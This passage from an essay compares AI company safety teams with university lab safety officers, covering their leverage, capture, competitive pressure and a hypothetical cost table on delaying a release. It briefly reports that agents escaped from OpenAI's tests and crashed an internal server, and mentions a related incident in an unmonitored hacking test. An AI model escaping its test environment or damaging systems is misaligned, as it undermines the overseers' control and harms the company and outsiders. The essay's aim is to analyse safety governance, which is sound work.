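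A company probably has fewer researchers whom nobody dares to correct than a university does, but its staff may be afraid to delay some projects. The coordinators described by Basbug and colleagues gave up on a professor who had money and a permanent post. In Robinson's account of OpenAI, the obstacle is the launch schedule, which senior executives set. Support from those executives is therefore even more important than it is in a university, and it is harder to get when they are in a hurry themselves.

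### Are safety staff as dependent as EHS officers?

Like Eastern's biosafety officers, AI safety staff cannot choose whom they advise, and they need those people's cooperation. They also need computing power that product teams want. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026 forced the company to stop taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month service. When a company lacks the computing power to serve new paying customers, its safety team may have trouble getting a share.

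In other ways, AI safety staff are better placed than EHS officers. Many are accomplished researchers who could do the work they assess, so colleagues cannot easily dismiss them for not understanding it. They can also find another job, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI. Robinson's resignation received national news coverage, which an EHS officer's resignation would be unlikely to get.

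Safety staff have leverage if they can threaten to resign, but each person can use it only once, and the company then loses someone who knew where its problems were. Well-known staff are best able to resign. A junior evaluator with a work visa, or with shares that are about to become valuable, may be no freer to leave than a postdoc who needs a reference.

A safety specialist who is also a researcher may hope to join a training team later, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This adds to the risk of capture that exists in any embedded role.

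### Would the same devices work?

In a chemistry laboratory, the people who take risks are often the ones who get hurt, but if an AI system helps a criminal or attacks another company, most of the harm falls on outsiders. The scientists in Silbey's study complied just for show with rules that seemed to protect only the environment, and AI researchers may likewise be least careful about dangers to strangers.

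When researchers aren't concerned about the danger to another company, safety staff can sometimes persuade them by pointing to harm to their own company or research. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests also crashed an internal server. An agent that escapes from a test has probably also spoiled the result, and researchers may care about wasting a week of computing.

Companies also differ from universities in how much power their chief executives have. In a loosely coupled university, an order from the top may change little in a laboratory, and the university could not easily stop all its chemists at once. A company can act faster, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the Hugging Face incident.

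The same concentration of power makes safety arrangements fragile, because an executive who can halt every training run can also abolish the team that recommended the halt. In a university, reporting to the president helps safety staff mainly by adding authority over professors. Executives at an AI company already have that authority over researchers, so reporting to the board is valuable mainly because the board can protect the safety team from the executives.

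The last difference is competition, though laboratories also compete with one another. An AI company that falls behind may lose customers, investors and staff, and its leaders may think a less careful rival will take its place.

A hypothetical example shows how competition and harm to outsiders combine. Suppose that releasing a model now has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and that a short delay would remove the danger. The expected damage is $200 million, of which the company would bear only a quarter, $50 million, through lawsuits and lost business. Delaying would cost the company $100 million if rivals did not delay, but $30 million if they did.

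| Whose losses count | Expected loss from releasing now | If the company delays alone ($100 million) | If rivals delay too ($30 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $200 million | Delay | Delay |
| Only the company's | $50 million | Release | Delay |

A safety officer with perfect information and a direct line to the chief executive would still lose the argument in the bottom row if the company had to delay alone and the chief executive counted only the company's losses. The chief executive would understand the danger but decide that avoiding it costs too much. Embedding more specialists or promoting the officer would not change that decision. Making the company pay for more of the damage would, and so would a rule that bound its rivals.

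OpenAI's leaders have made part of this argument. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI later proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

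The example leaves out cases where leaders would have delayed if they had known the facts. The Hugging Face incident was probably one of them. Stopping an unmonitored hacking test for a day would have done OpenAI little harm. Staff misjudged the warning signs, and nobody senior seems to have decided that the risk was worth taking. University laboratories have long had this problem too, and their similarity to AI companies is strongest on this point.
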